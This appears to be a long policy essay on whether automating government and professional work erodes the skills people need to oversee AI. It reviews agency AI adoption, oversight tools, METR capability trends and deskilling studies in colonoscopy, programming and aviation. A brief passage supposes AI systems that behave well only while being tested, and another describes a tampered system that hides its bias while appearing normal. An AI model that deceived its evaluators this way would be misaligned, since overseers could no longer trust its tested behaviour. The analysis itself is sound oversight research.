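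Agencies have been slower to build the ability to oversee these systems. They classed 445 uses as high-impact in 2025, meaning the AI's output is the principal basis for a consequential decision. For more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation, agencies did not report some of the risk information that the White House budget office requires, such as details of testing, monitoring or appeals. An agency may have run a test without reporting it, but then neither Congress nor the public can check. Contractors had worked on 72% of the fully deployed systems for which agencies gave development details. Brookings found only 160 listings since the start of 2025 for full-time federal jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

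Agencies may also be failing to learn from the AI systems they buy. *GAO Says Agencies Should Reflect On AI Procurements* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports GAO's finding that agencies do not systematically collect lessons from these purchases, despite White House guidance. Without such records, an agency could buy AI systems for years and be little better prepared to buy the next one.

Some agencies are trying to build skills and controls as they adopt AI. At the October 2026 conference that Will covered, a State Department official said new US diplomats learn in training how they should and should not use AI. The National Nuclear Security Administration allows only specific models and monitors them continuously. The State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week, which could give them time to check AI systems if managers don't fill it with other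 work.

### Tools that could arrive before the dangers

Automation could also help overseers by making entirely new kinds of oversight possible. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, considers tools that could reduce existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. It describes three classes:

- Epistemic tools help people understand what is happening and what might happen next. They include forecasting systems, fact-checkers and AI that helps people think through moral and philosophical questions.
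- Coordination tools help groups reach agreements and keep them. An AI system could negotiate on someone's behalf, or inspect a weapons site without leaking the secrets it saw there.
- Risk-targeted tools deal with particular dangers. Examples are automated research on AI safety, stronger information security, and systems that screen for dangerous viruses.

Companies will probably build most valuable tools eventually, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concentrate on timing. Suppose AI will make it easier to create a dangerous virus in 24 months, but a good screening system won't be ready for 28 months, leaving people exposed for four months. If developers finished the screening system six months sooner, it would be ready two months before the danger. Speeding up all AI progress by six months would not help, because the danger would also arrive six months sooner and people would still be exposed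 for four months.

Developers could make a useful tool available sooner by collecting training data for it, creating tests of its performance, or building software that helps an existing model do the task. They could also persuade AI companies to give it more computing power. Others could improve its interface or prepare institutions to use it, since a screening system does little good until someone buys it. One group can often do these things alone, whereas delaying a dangerous application may require many people to agree.

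When a helpful tool and a danger depend on the same ability, it is harder to change which comes first. For example, a model that can automate AI safety research may also be able to automate research on making AI more powerful. Which research advances faster would then depend largely on how companies divide their computing power, and they may have stronger commercial reasons to use it to make AI more powerful.

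Institutions can prepare by standardising their procedures and documenting examples of good work, which developers can use to train AI tools. A tax office, for example, could record how its best examiners reach their decisions. Those records could also help to replace the examiners, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the Codifier's Curse.

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes in more detail what such tools might look like, and several would be useful to an overseer. One would track how reliable a company's past statements on a subject have been. Another would brief officials on the relevant facts before a decision, and a third would gather and analyse public information. The sketches also include confidential monitoring, in which two parties let a trusted AI system inspect their sensitive information to verify that both are keeping an agreement, without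 showing that information to each other. Rival AI developers might use this to verify that they are all complying with a shared limit on training, without revealing how they train their models.

These are proposals, and some depend on technology that does not exist. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* states that nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes automated negotiation would need, or the verifiable neutrality that the full version of an AI arbitrator would need. It suggests starting cautiously, by giving an AI arbitrator all the evidence in a dispute and having it reach its own conclusion while the normal process produces the actual decision. A tax office could do the same with appeals, which would show it where the AI goes wrong and keep its staff in practice. Forethought has also acknowledged that a lack of trust in the underlying models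 may hold some tools back. Experiments are needed to find out how well AI tools detect errors in practice.

Even with excellent verification tools, people would still have to make a political decision about how much certainty they need. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, gives the example of the early 1960s talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from a technical calculation. They eventually signed a treaty that left out underground tests. Better instruments might have narrowed the disagreement, but each government would still have had to decide how much risk of cheating to accept.

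### Dependence, subversion and a growing appetite

Vaintrob concedes that relying on AI may weaken the government's oversight of AI companies, especially if the government automates critical work and has few suppliers to choose from. A regulator that used a company's model to monitor the industry would disrupt its own work by ordering the company to withdraw that model, so it would have a reason to hesitate even if the company put no pressure on it.

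She answers that an agency without AI expertise is dependent too, because it can't judge what companies tell it or compare their products. She recommends hiring technical staff, keeping the AI market competitive and separating decisions about buying AI from decisions about regulating it. Her argument is a good one for employing experts but a weaker one for automating the agency's own work, since experts can test companies' models at an agency that still makes its decisions by hand.

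Dependence doesn't always stop a government from acting against a supplier. Brookings describes how the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, in a dispute over perceived political bias, surveillance and the autonomous use of AI in war. But such a dispute is easier for a government that has other suppliers than for one that relies on a single company.

Subversion is harder to guard against. Whoever controls an agency's AI systems might influence its decisions, access sensitive data, or make certain behaviour difficult to change later. If someone altered an export-control system to overlook one network of buyers, it could still catch everyone else and appear to work normally. Vaintrob warns that officials might unknowingly come to rely on systems that someone has shaped to advance an agenda.

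She also accepts that even steady adoption could make officials less wary of AI and lead them to want more automation than the government can safely handle. Some recent decisions fit this concern, but they are weak evidence that adoption itself makes people careless, because they may owe more to a change of administration than to officials' experience with AI. The Biden administration required extra information about systems that controlled or significantly influenced certain outcomes, while the Trump administration requires it only where AI is the principal basis for them. Brookings found that most of the high-risk uses it could match between 2024 and 2025 kept that label, but 32 lost it, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably does not need the additional risk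 checks, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

Greater government use of AI might also encourage other countries to automate recklessly and bring more investment into AI development, leaving less time to prepare for dangerous systems. Vaintrob thinks that careful preparation can reduce all these risks but not eliminate them, and she rejects a general policy of either speeding up or slowing down. She favours safeguards that are easy to follow, because agencies drop burdensome ones in a crisis. She also wants backup systems for catastrophic failures, possibly including qualified staff who can step in. These staff would need to keep the skills that, on the opposing view, people lose when their work is automated.

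### Could outsiders help in an emergency?

In case the government adopts AI too late, Vaintrob proposes standby teams of AI experts who could move into agencies during a crisis, bringing monitoring tools and procedures prepared in advance. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act already allows some outside experts to work temporarily in federal agencies.

An agency would still have to adopt whatever the outsiders brought. Managers would have to approve it, purchasing staff might have to arrange a contract, and employees would have to learn to use it. These steps are much of what makes government slow, so a finished tool from outside might save little time.

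Experience with the US Tech Force, a government programme that recruits technologists, suggests what would delay an emergency team. LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, notes that security clearances can take months and recommends interim clearances to avoid the wait. Brookings adds that people on short appointments need help from career staff who understand an agency's purchasing rules and daily work. An emergency team would have a better chance if its members already had clearances and had practised with staff on the agency's systems. The agency would have to arrange that before the crisis, while it still had experienced people for the team to work with.

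## The case that institutions will adapt as they have before

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to learn to control AI much as they learned to control electricity, cars and the internet. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), uses "normal" to mean that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, because it will change society over decades and institutions will have time to adjust. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

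### Why new capabilities take so long to spread

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting organisations to use those products well. Even a sudden invention comes into use slowly. Electricity did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once factory owners had rearranged their buildings around production lines, given workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people, all of which took experimentation.

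Organisations that adopt AI face similar delays. Much of what their staff know is tacit, so developers can't simply collect it as training data. Where mistakes are dangerous, developers also have to proceed in small steps. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop, because companies couldn't safely gather experience on public roads at that speed.

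Slow adoption gives overseers time to prepare, but it can also leave regulators behind the companies they regulate, as Vaintrob fears. Narayanan and Kapoor see risks in adopting AI too quickly and too slowly. New York City launched a poorly tested chatbot that told businesses to break the law, but a government that moves too slowly may end up with private companies carrying out basic public functions with less accountability.

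### From doing the work to supervising it

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs, as controlling machines did in factories. They think a person who has to approve every AI decision usually becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less careful competitor, which is close to what Mitchell and colleagues say about approval fatigue. Narayanan and Kapoor instead prefer ordinary engineering safeguards: regular audits, limits on what a system can access, actions that people can reverse, and automatic shutdown when something looks wrong. For example, a tax office could let a model rank returns but not start audits, and have it shut down automatically if it flagged three times as many returns as usual.

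In a talk to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan compared this change to the move from rowing boats to ships with engines. Nobody rows a modern ship, but dozens of people may have specialised jobs in steering and running it. His main evidence comes from software engineering. AI has sped up writing and debugging code, which was perhaps a third of the work, but engineers still have to decide what to build and understand the result well enough to take responsibility for it.

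The comparison doesn't settle whether supervisors still need the old skill. A ship's navigator doesn't, but a tax examiner may. Narayanan himself warns of a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and lose what little skill they had. He recommends mastering a task before using AI to do it faster, and he spends about ten hours a week learning new subjects and ways of working. A professor can choose to do this, but an examiner with a quota of returns can do it only if managers allow the time.

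Catalini and colleagues expect competition to put firms that pay for careful checking at a disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies in many industries, including meatpacking, mining, steamboats and aviation, have raced to cut safety costs, and that these races end once regulation makes companies bear the cost of their accidents. They add that safety has been an advantage in self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads and the more aggressive Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. Their argument is good where people can trace an accident to a company, but weaker for the hidden faults that Catalini and colleagues describe. Their analysis also excludes military AI.

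### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said in 2026

They have kept their main argument but become more explicit about when it would fail. In 2025 they thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, might be possible, but they expected AI's role in research to grow gradually. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan said their framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, which recursive self-improvement could cause. In a September post, he wrote that people remain a bottleneck in AI research, which helps keep them in control. Fully automating that research could end their control, so he considers full automation a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. He therefore accepts that ordinary adaptation might not be enough if companies reach that point.

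Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also want institutions to change a great deal. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they announced a new research organisation to study how society can adapt to AI. They describe existing institutions as a source of stability but say they need "serious reforms". They criticise both people who treat today's organisations as fixed and people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle.

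Their main defence is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. It comes from many modest measures, such as reporting accidents, protecting whistleblowers, building early-warning systems and employing technical experts in government. They cite the internet as a precedent in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves, caused billions of dollars of damage. The response was to improve browsers and operating systems, fix flaws faster and pay people to report them, rather than to restrict access to computers.

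Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this transition was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also say that resilience depends on ordinary policymaking, which the US government does badly. The government has to pass laws, fund defences and coordinate many agencies. Yet they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. Their argument therefore gives better reasons for building resilience than for expecting the government to build it.

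### How institutions learn from failure

Institutions often adapt through a cycle of failure and reform, and each step has its own requirements:

1. Something fails visibly. People have to notice the failure, and society has to survive it in good enough shape to respond.
2. Investigators work out what happened. They need evidence, and the failure has to have a cause they can explain.
3. A legislature, regulator or profession responds with a new rule or a new kind of job. Someone needs the authority to do this.
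4. People change how they work. They need enough time to do so before the technology makes the new rule obsolete.

Aviation offers an example of institutions adapting after a failure. In February 2009 an airliner stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed, killing 50 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, concluded a year later that the captain had responded wrongly to the stall warning. Congress ordered better training in August 2010. In November 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration issued a rule that made airline pilots practise recovering from full stalls in simulators, and gave airlines until March 2019 to comply. The rule addressed the cause of the crash, but putting it fully into practice took about ten years from the accident.

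Aircraft meet the requirements unusually well. Crashes are obvious, flight recorders preserve the evidence, and next year's planes fly much like this year's. Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a contrast. Researchers still dispute how much harm its recommendation algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act. An automated tax office could resemble either case. Taxpayers would complain within days if its model sent out a million wrong bills, but if it failed to detect one kind of fraud, nobody might notice for years.

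Some AI failures might also be too severe to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI speculative, because they expect organisations to require a system to work reliably on minor tasks before using it for major ones. This precaution protects against systems that also fail on minor tasks, but not against those that behave well only during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI tools to help detect it. Their case therefore depends partly on AI-assisted oversight, in which people use AI tools to help check other AI systems.

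### Can the cycle run fast enough?

AI may improve too quickly for institutions to finish adapting. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that time horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

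Two years contain about 6.7 doublings, so at this rate the time horizon would grow by a factor of

$$2^{24/3.6} \approx 100$$

That would take the time horizon from 27 hours to about 2,700, which is more than a year of full-time work. The stall-training rule came 57 months after the crash, long enough for almost 16 doublings, or more than 50,000-fold growth. The trend is not reliable that far ahead. But even if time horizons doubled only once a year, they would grow about 27-fold in that time, and a rule based on the original failure might apply to a system that nobody used any more.

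The estimate of the growth rate seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in doubling time either way would put two years' growth between about 65-fold and 170-fold. The time horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time.

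AI research may be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it. METR's assessment also illustrates how hard it can be for outsiders to investigate, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

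Regulators can respond much faster if they already have the authority to act. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. At METR's estimated rate, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete grows by only about 15% in three weeks. An agency that can already suspend an AI system is much better placed than one that must wait for a new law, although suspension is only a temporary answer if nobody knows how to fix the system.

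### Capability is not deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a model's abilities can grow a hundredfold without institutions changing nearly as much. Many jobs require judgement as well as work that is easy to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

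Organisations also need AI to be reliable. Narayanan's team tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An AI agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on the same 70% of tasks, or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any task. A tax office could safely give the first kind of agent the tasks it does well, but would have to check everything the second kind did. Such problems may help explain why so many of the AI uses that US agencies report are still at the pilot stage or earlier.

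This reply works less well for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it. Slow adoption also doesn't protect against criminals, who, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, don't have to reorganise an institution before using AI to cause harm. Adoption could also speed up after a slow start. An agency might spend five years redesigning its work around an AI service, then receive a far more capable model as a routine update. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had not seen rapid adoption in consequential tasks, and that the speed of adoption would be a key thing to watch.

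### Where the three views disagree

The case that automation wears down oversight, the case that it builds capacity and the case that institutions will adapt depend on different answers to these factual questions:

- Do people lose the skill to check machines, and do newcomers ever acquire it? Bainbridge's argument depends on such losses. Narayanan and Vaintrob can accept some loss if people keep practising or learn other skills that serve as well.
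- Can an organisation take work back when an automated system fails? Vaintrob's plan for backup staff assumes that it can, at least for critical work.
- Do automated public agencies still find and correct their errors?
- How long do regulators take to turn a failure into a rule that works, and does the rule still work for the next system? Financial regulators have been through this cycle with automated trading.
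- When AI does much of the research, do people still understand the results well enough to direct it?
- Do AI checkers catch the mistakes people miss, or do they share the blind spots of the systems they check? Catalini and colleagues assume shared blind spots, while Vaintrob, Narayanan and Kapoor all expect AI tools to help defenders.
- How soon after a capability appears do organisations trust it with consequential decisions? If it takes decades, institutions may have time to learn from several failures. If it takes months, they will have to rely largely on the skills, tools and legal powers they already have.

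## Whether people lose the skills they need to check machines

Someone who does a task badly without AI may have lost the skill or never learned it. They may also still have the skill but have stopped using it, like a driver who follows satellite navigation and no longer reads road signs. An institution could probably correct that habit faster than it could restore or teach the skill.

Most studies measure how well people do a task after they lose access to AI, but that alone doesn't show which of these has happened. Very few test whether people can catch a machine's mistakes.

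### Experienced doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence of skill erosion among professionals comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the video in real time. Hospitals judge endoscopists partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma.

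*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged over 27 years' experience. In the three months before AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 procedures they did without AI, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

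The study compared the months before AI with the months after it. This comparison was not randomised, although the four centres were taking part in a randomised trial in which the date determined whether the AI was on. Anything else that changed that winter could also have affected the detection rate.

One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that heavier workloads could have left doctors tired or short of time. The increase probably overstates the extra work, because some of these procedures replaced screening colonoscopies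 that the study didn't count.

A change in the patients is harder to rule out. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had needed a colonoscopy. They also had no record of how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, identifies this as an important omission because inspection time can strongly affect how much endoscopists find.

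The fall also varied between endoscopists and between centres. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started high. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell most at those centres, but it explains less well why they fell at all four.

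Endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The endoscopists may instead have missed only small growths, which are easier to overlook. Advanced adenomas were too rare in the study to settle the question.

### Why detection was also lower with AI

In the months after endoscopists began using AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of the procedures they did with it (186 of 734) and 22.4% of those they did without it. Before they had AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures.

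If the endoscopists had merely come to depend on AI, they should have done badly without it and well with it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same system raised the detection rate by about 20% in relative terms. An increase of that size would have taken the rate from 28.4% to about 34%.

One explanation is that the endoscopists became less careful in general, and the AI made up for only part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI may make doctors less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment in which viewers' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI helped them. They also suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the unaided results used for comparison came from doctors who had already been using it.

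Another explanation is that something else lowered detection in every procedure that winter. If the patients from the waiting lists had fewer adenomas, for example, endoscopists would have found fewer with or without AI. In that case, the AI raised detection by about three points, from 22.4% to 25.3%, and the endoscopists lost no skill. Chance may also have contributed to the difference between 28.4% and 25.3%, which is not statistically significant after adjustment.

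To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow endoscopists who had no access to AI over the same months. If those endoscopists' detection rates also fell, AI probably did not cause the decline. The Polish study had no such group, and the low detection rate with AI is a good reason to take the other causes seriously.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost a skill. They still did almost half their procedures without AI, so they hadn't stopped practising. Osmani doubted that three months could erase an ability built up over 27 years, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a related explanation, "skill reallocation", in which doctors give less attention to what the machine does reliably and more to other parts of the procedure. This becomes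 dangerous if nobody preserves the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

### Later results from Japan and Norway

Two other studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years. The centre installed AI in half its rooms, and the researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Endoscopists improved over time, even in the rooms without AI, if they had found adenomas in at least 25% of procedures before it was installed. Those with lower initial rates neither improved nor declined when working unaided.

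These results count against the idea that working with AI inevitably weakens unaided skill. But endoscopists may improve over three years for many reasons, and the study did not compare them with a group that never used AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the findings but notes that the study included no beginners and that some of its authors had helped develop the AI system.

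The study closest to a replication of the Polish one comes from Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often they found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across. The Norwegian percentages below therefore measure something different from the Polish ones, so only the changes along each row can be compared.

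| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegians' odds of finding a polyp barely changed. After AI, the odds were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding estimate in Poland was 0.70, which is below that interval, so the Norwegian results are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of that size.

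AI clearly helped the less experienced endoscopists while they used it. Their rate looks higher afterwards than before, but the increase almost disappears after adjusting for differences between endoscopists, because those with the lowest rates did few of the final procedures. They also gained an average of 17 months' experience between the first and last phases. If they would normally have improved over that time, AI could have harmed their learning somewhat even though their rate barely changed. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase, which makes their results less certain.

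Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that AI may reduce performance only temporarily. But the Norwegian study can't show that people recover, because nobody measured the doctors' unaided performance during the months when they used AI, so there may have been no loss to recover from. Like the Polish doctors, the Japanese endoscopists kept using AI throughout, but their unaided work didn't decline.

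None of the three studies tested what happens when a machine takes over the whole task. Endoscopists using AI still had to inspect the bowel themselves. A tax examiner who goes five years without choosing audits gets much less practice, so the reassuring results from Japan and Norway may not apply.

### Programmers learning a new tool

The evidence that AI can stop people learning is stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant that could write a complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

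According to Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%. The difference, about 0.74 standard deviations, is fairly large for such a short exercise. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this could have been chance.

The quiz focused on skills people need to supervise AI-written code: understanding the main concepts, reading code, and debugging (finding out why code fails). The gap was widest for debugging and narrowest for reading. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. They hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

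How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups. Three groups left most of the coding or debugging to the assistant, and their average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. The other three used it to understand the work, and their average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. Four people who only pasted in the assistant's code averaged 39%. Two others also had it write their code but then asked how the code worked, and they averaged 86%.

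These groups contained only two to seven people each. Participants chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway. The quiz came immediately after the tasks, so it measured what people had picked up that day, not how well they could do the job a year later. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model that people used by typing questions into a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents that write code without waiting for questions, but they didn't test this.

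### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants had an AI assistant that would give them the answers, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

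| Final problems | Solved after using AI | Solved by those without AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by those without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a flaw that probably exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but participants with AI could pass this test by asking for the answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only six of the 191 with AI, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before giving anyone AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. That gap was still statistically significant,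 but the difference in skipping was not.

In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% for people who weren't given AI. But participants who had AI and ignored it solved 89%. This suggests that the people who chose to work unaided were already more able or more determined, so the differences between users may not be entirely due to how they used AI.

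Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions, but the people working alone may have done better because they had just practised on a series of problems that many of the AI users hadn't solved for themselves. Liu and colleagues also suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel more tiring, so people give up sooner. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and professionals with a duty to get things right might try harder. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so they don't know whether the effects last for hours or years.

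Other experiments found similar effects. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse after losing access to it. Their performance depended more on how much reasoning they had done themselves than on how often they had asked for help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that encouraged people to think about how they were using AI. People who received this feedback handed over less of the work, and their later unaided scores were close to, but no better than, those of people who had never had AI. Liu and colleagues also cite a trial in which high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse without it, though a version designed to tutor them caused less harm.

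Together, these experiments make it fairly clear that people learn less when AI does the thinking for them. They are much weaker evidence about careers, because the experiments with programmers, fractions, reading and puzzles were all short. A recruit might catch up later, or might keep handing the hard parts to AI and never catch up.

### Which flying skills fade

Older evidence comes from pilots who had supervised automation for years, though autopilots follow much more predictable rules than current AI systems do. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) studied 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers switched off more and more of the automation to see what the pilots could still do.

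The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a picture of where they are and keep updating it, which is "flat-out intellectual work". The researchers thought pilots might keep this ability if they actively followed the flight while the automation was on.

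This result is discouraging for oversight because an overseer relies more on understanding what a system is doing than on manual skill. But 16 pilots is a small sample, and the study tested them after years of automation without measuring their earlier skills.

Even people who have lost no skill can do badly when automation fails. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments that varied how much of the work machines did. More automation improved routine performance but left people less aware of what was happening and less able to cope when the machine failed. The harm was most likely once machines went beyond analysing information to choosing what to do. By that standard, a model that scores tax returns for an examiner is safer than one that selects the audits.

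These experiments were too short for anyone to lose their professional skills. People coped badly because they had lost track of the situation. An institution might address this by keeping them involved or giving them more time to take over. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, where many people and machines affect one another. The results are therefore better evidence that the danger exists in general than of its size in a particular office.

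### What this means for checking AI

Colonoscopy with AI resembles oversight because the endoscopist has to judge the places the AI marks and also find the growths it misses, which requires the ability to search unaided. A tax examiner needs a similar ability to find dishonest returns that a risk model did not flag.

The Japanese study's overall result was reassuring, but endoscopists found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI, with more than twice the rate for invasive cancer. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points this out and suggests that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. If so, people can keep their skills and still be worse at noticing what matters while a machine is helping them. The difference in detection needs confirmation, since the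 study compared matched groups of patients that may have differed in ways the matching missed.

Studies that ask people how well they can check AI are less useful than studies that test them. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times about how they solved problems, and interpreted their falling confidence as a sign that they were losing the ability to verify answers. But people may become less confident because they have discovered how hard verification is, which could make them more careful. To measure the ability itself, researchers would have to give people wrong answers and count how many they caught.

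A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could show the same model decisions, some of them wrong, to tax examiners who had used a risk model for five years and to others who had chosen audits by hand. They could count the errors each group found and the correct decisions it rejected, then repeat the test after two months of practice. If the examiners who had used the model did worse at first and then recovered, they had lost a skill or a habit that practice could restore. Adding recruits who had never worked without the model would show what newcomers had failed to learn. None of the studies of doctors, programmers or pilots did all of this.

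So far, the evidence supports part of the case that automation weakens oversight. The experiments give good support to Catalini and colleagues' assumption that people learn less when they do less of the work, at least over short periods. The evidence that experienced professionals forget their skills is weaker and varies by skill, though in one case accountants collectively forgot how to do routine tasks after years of automation.

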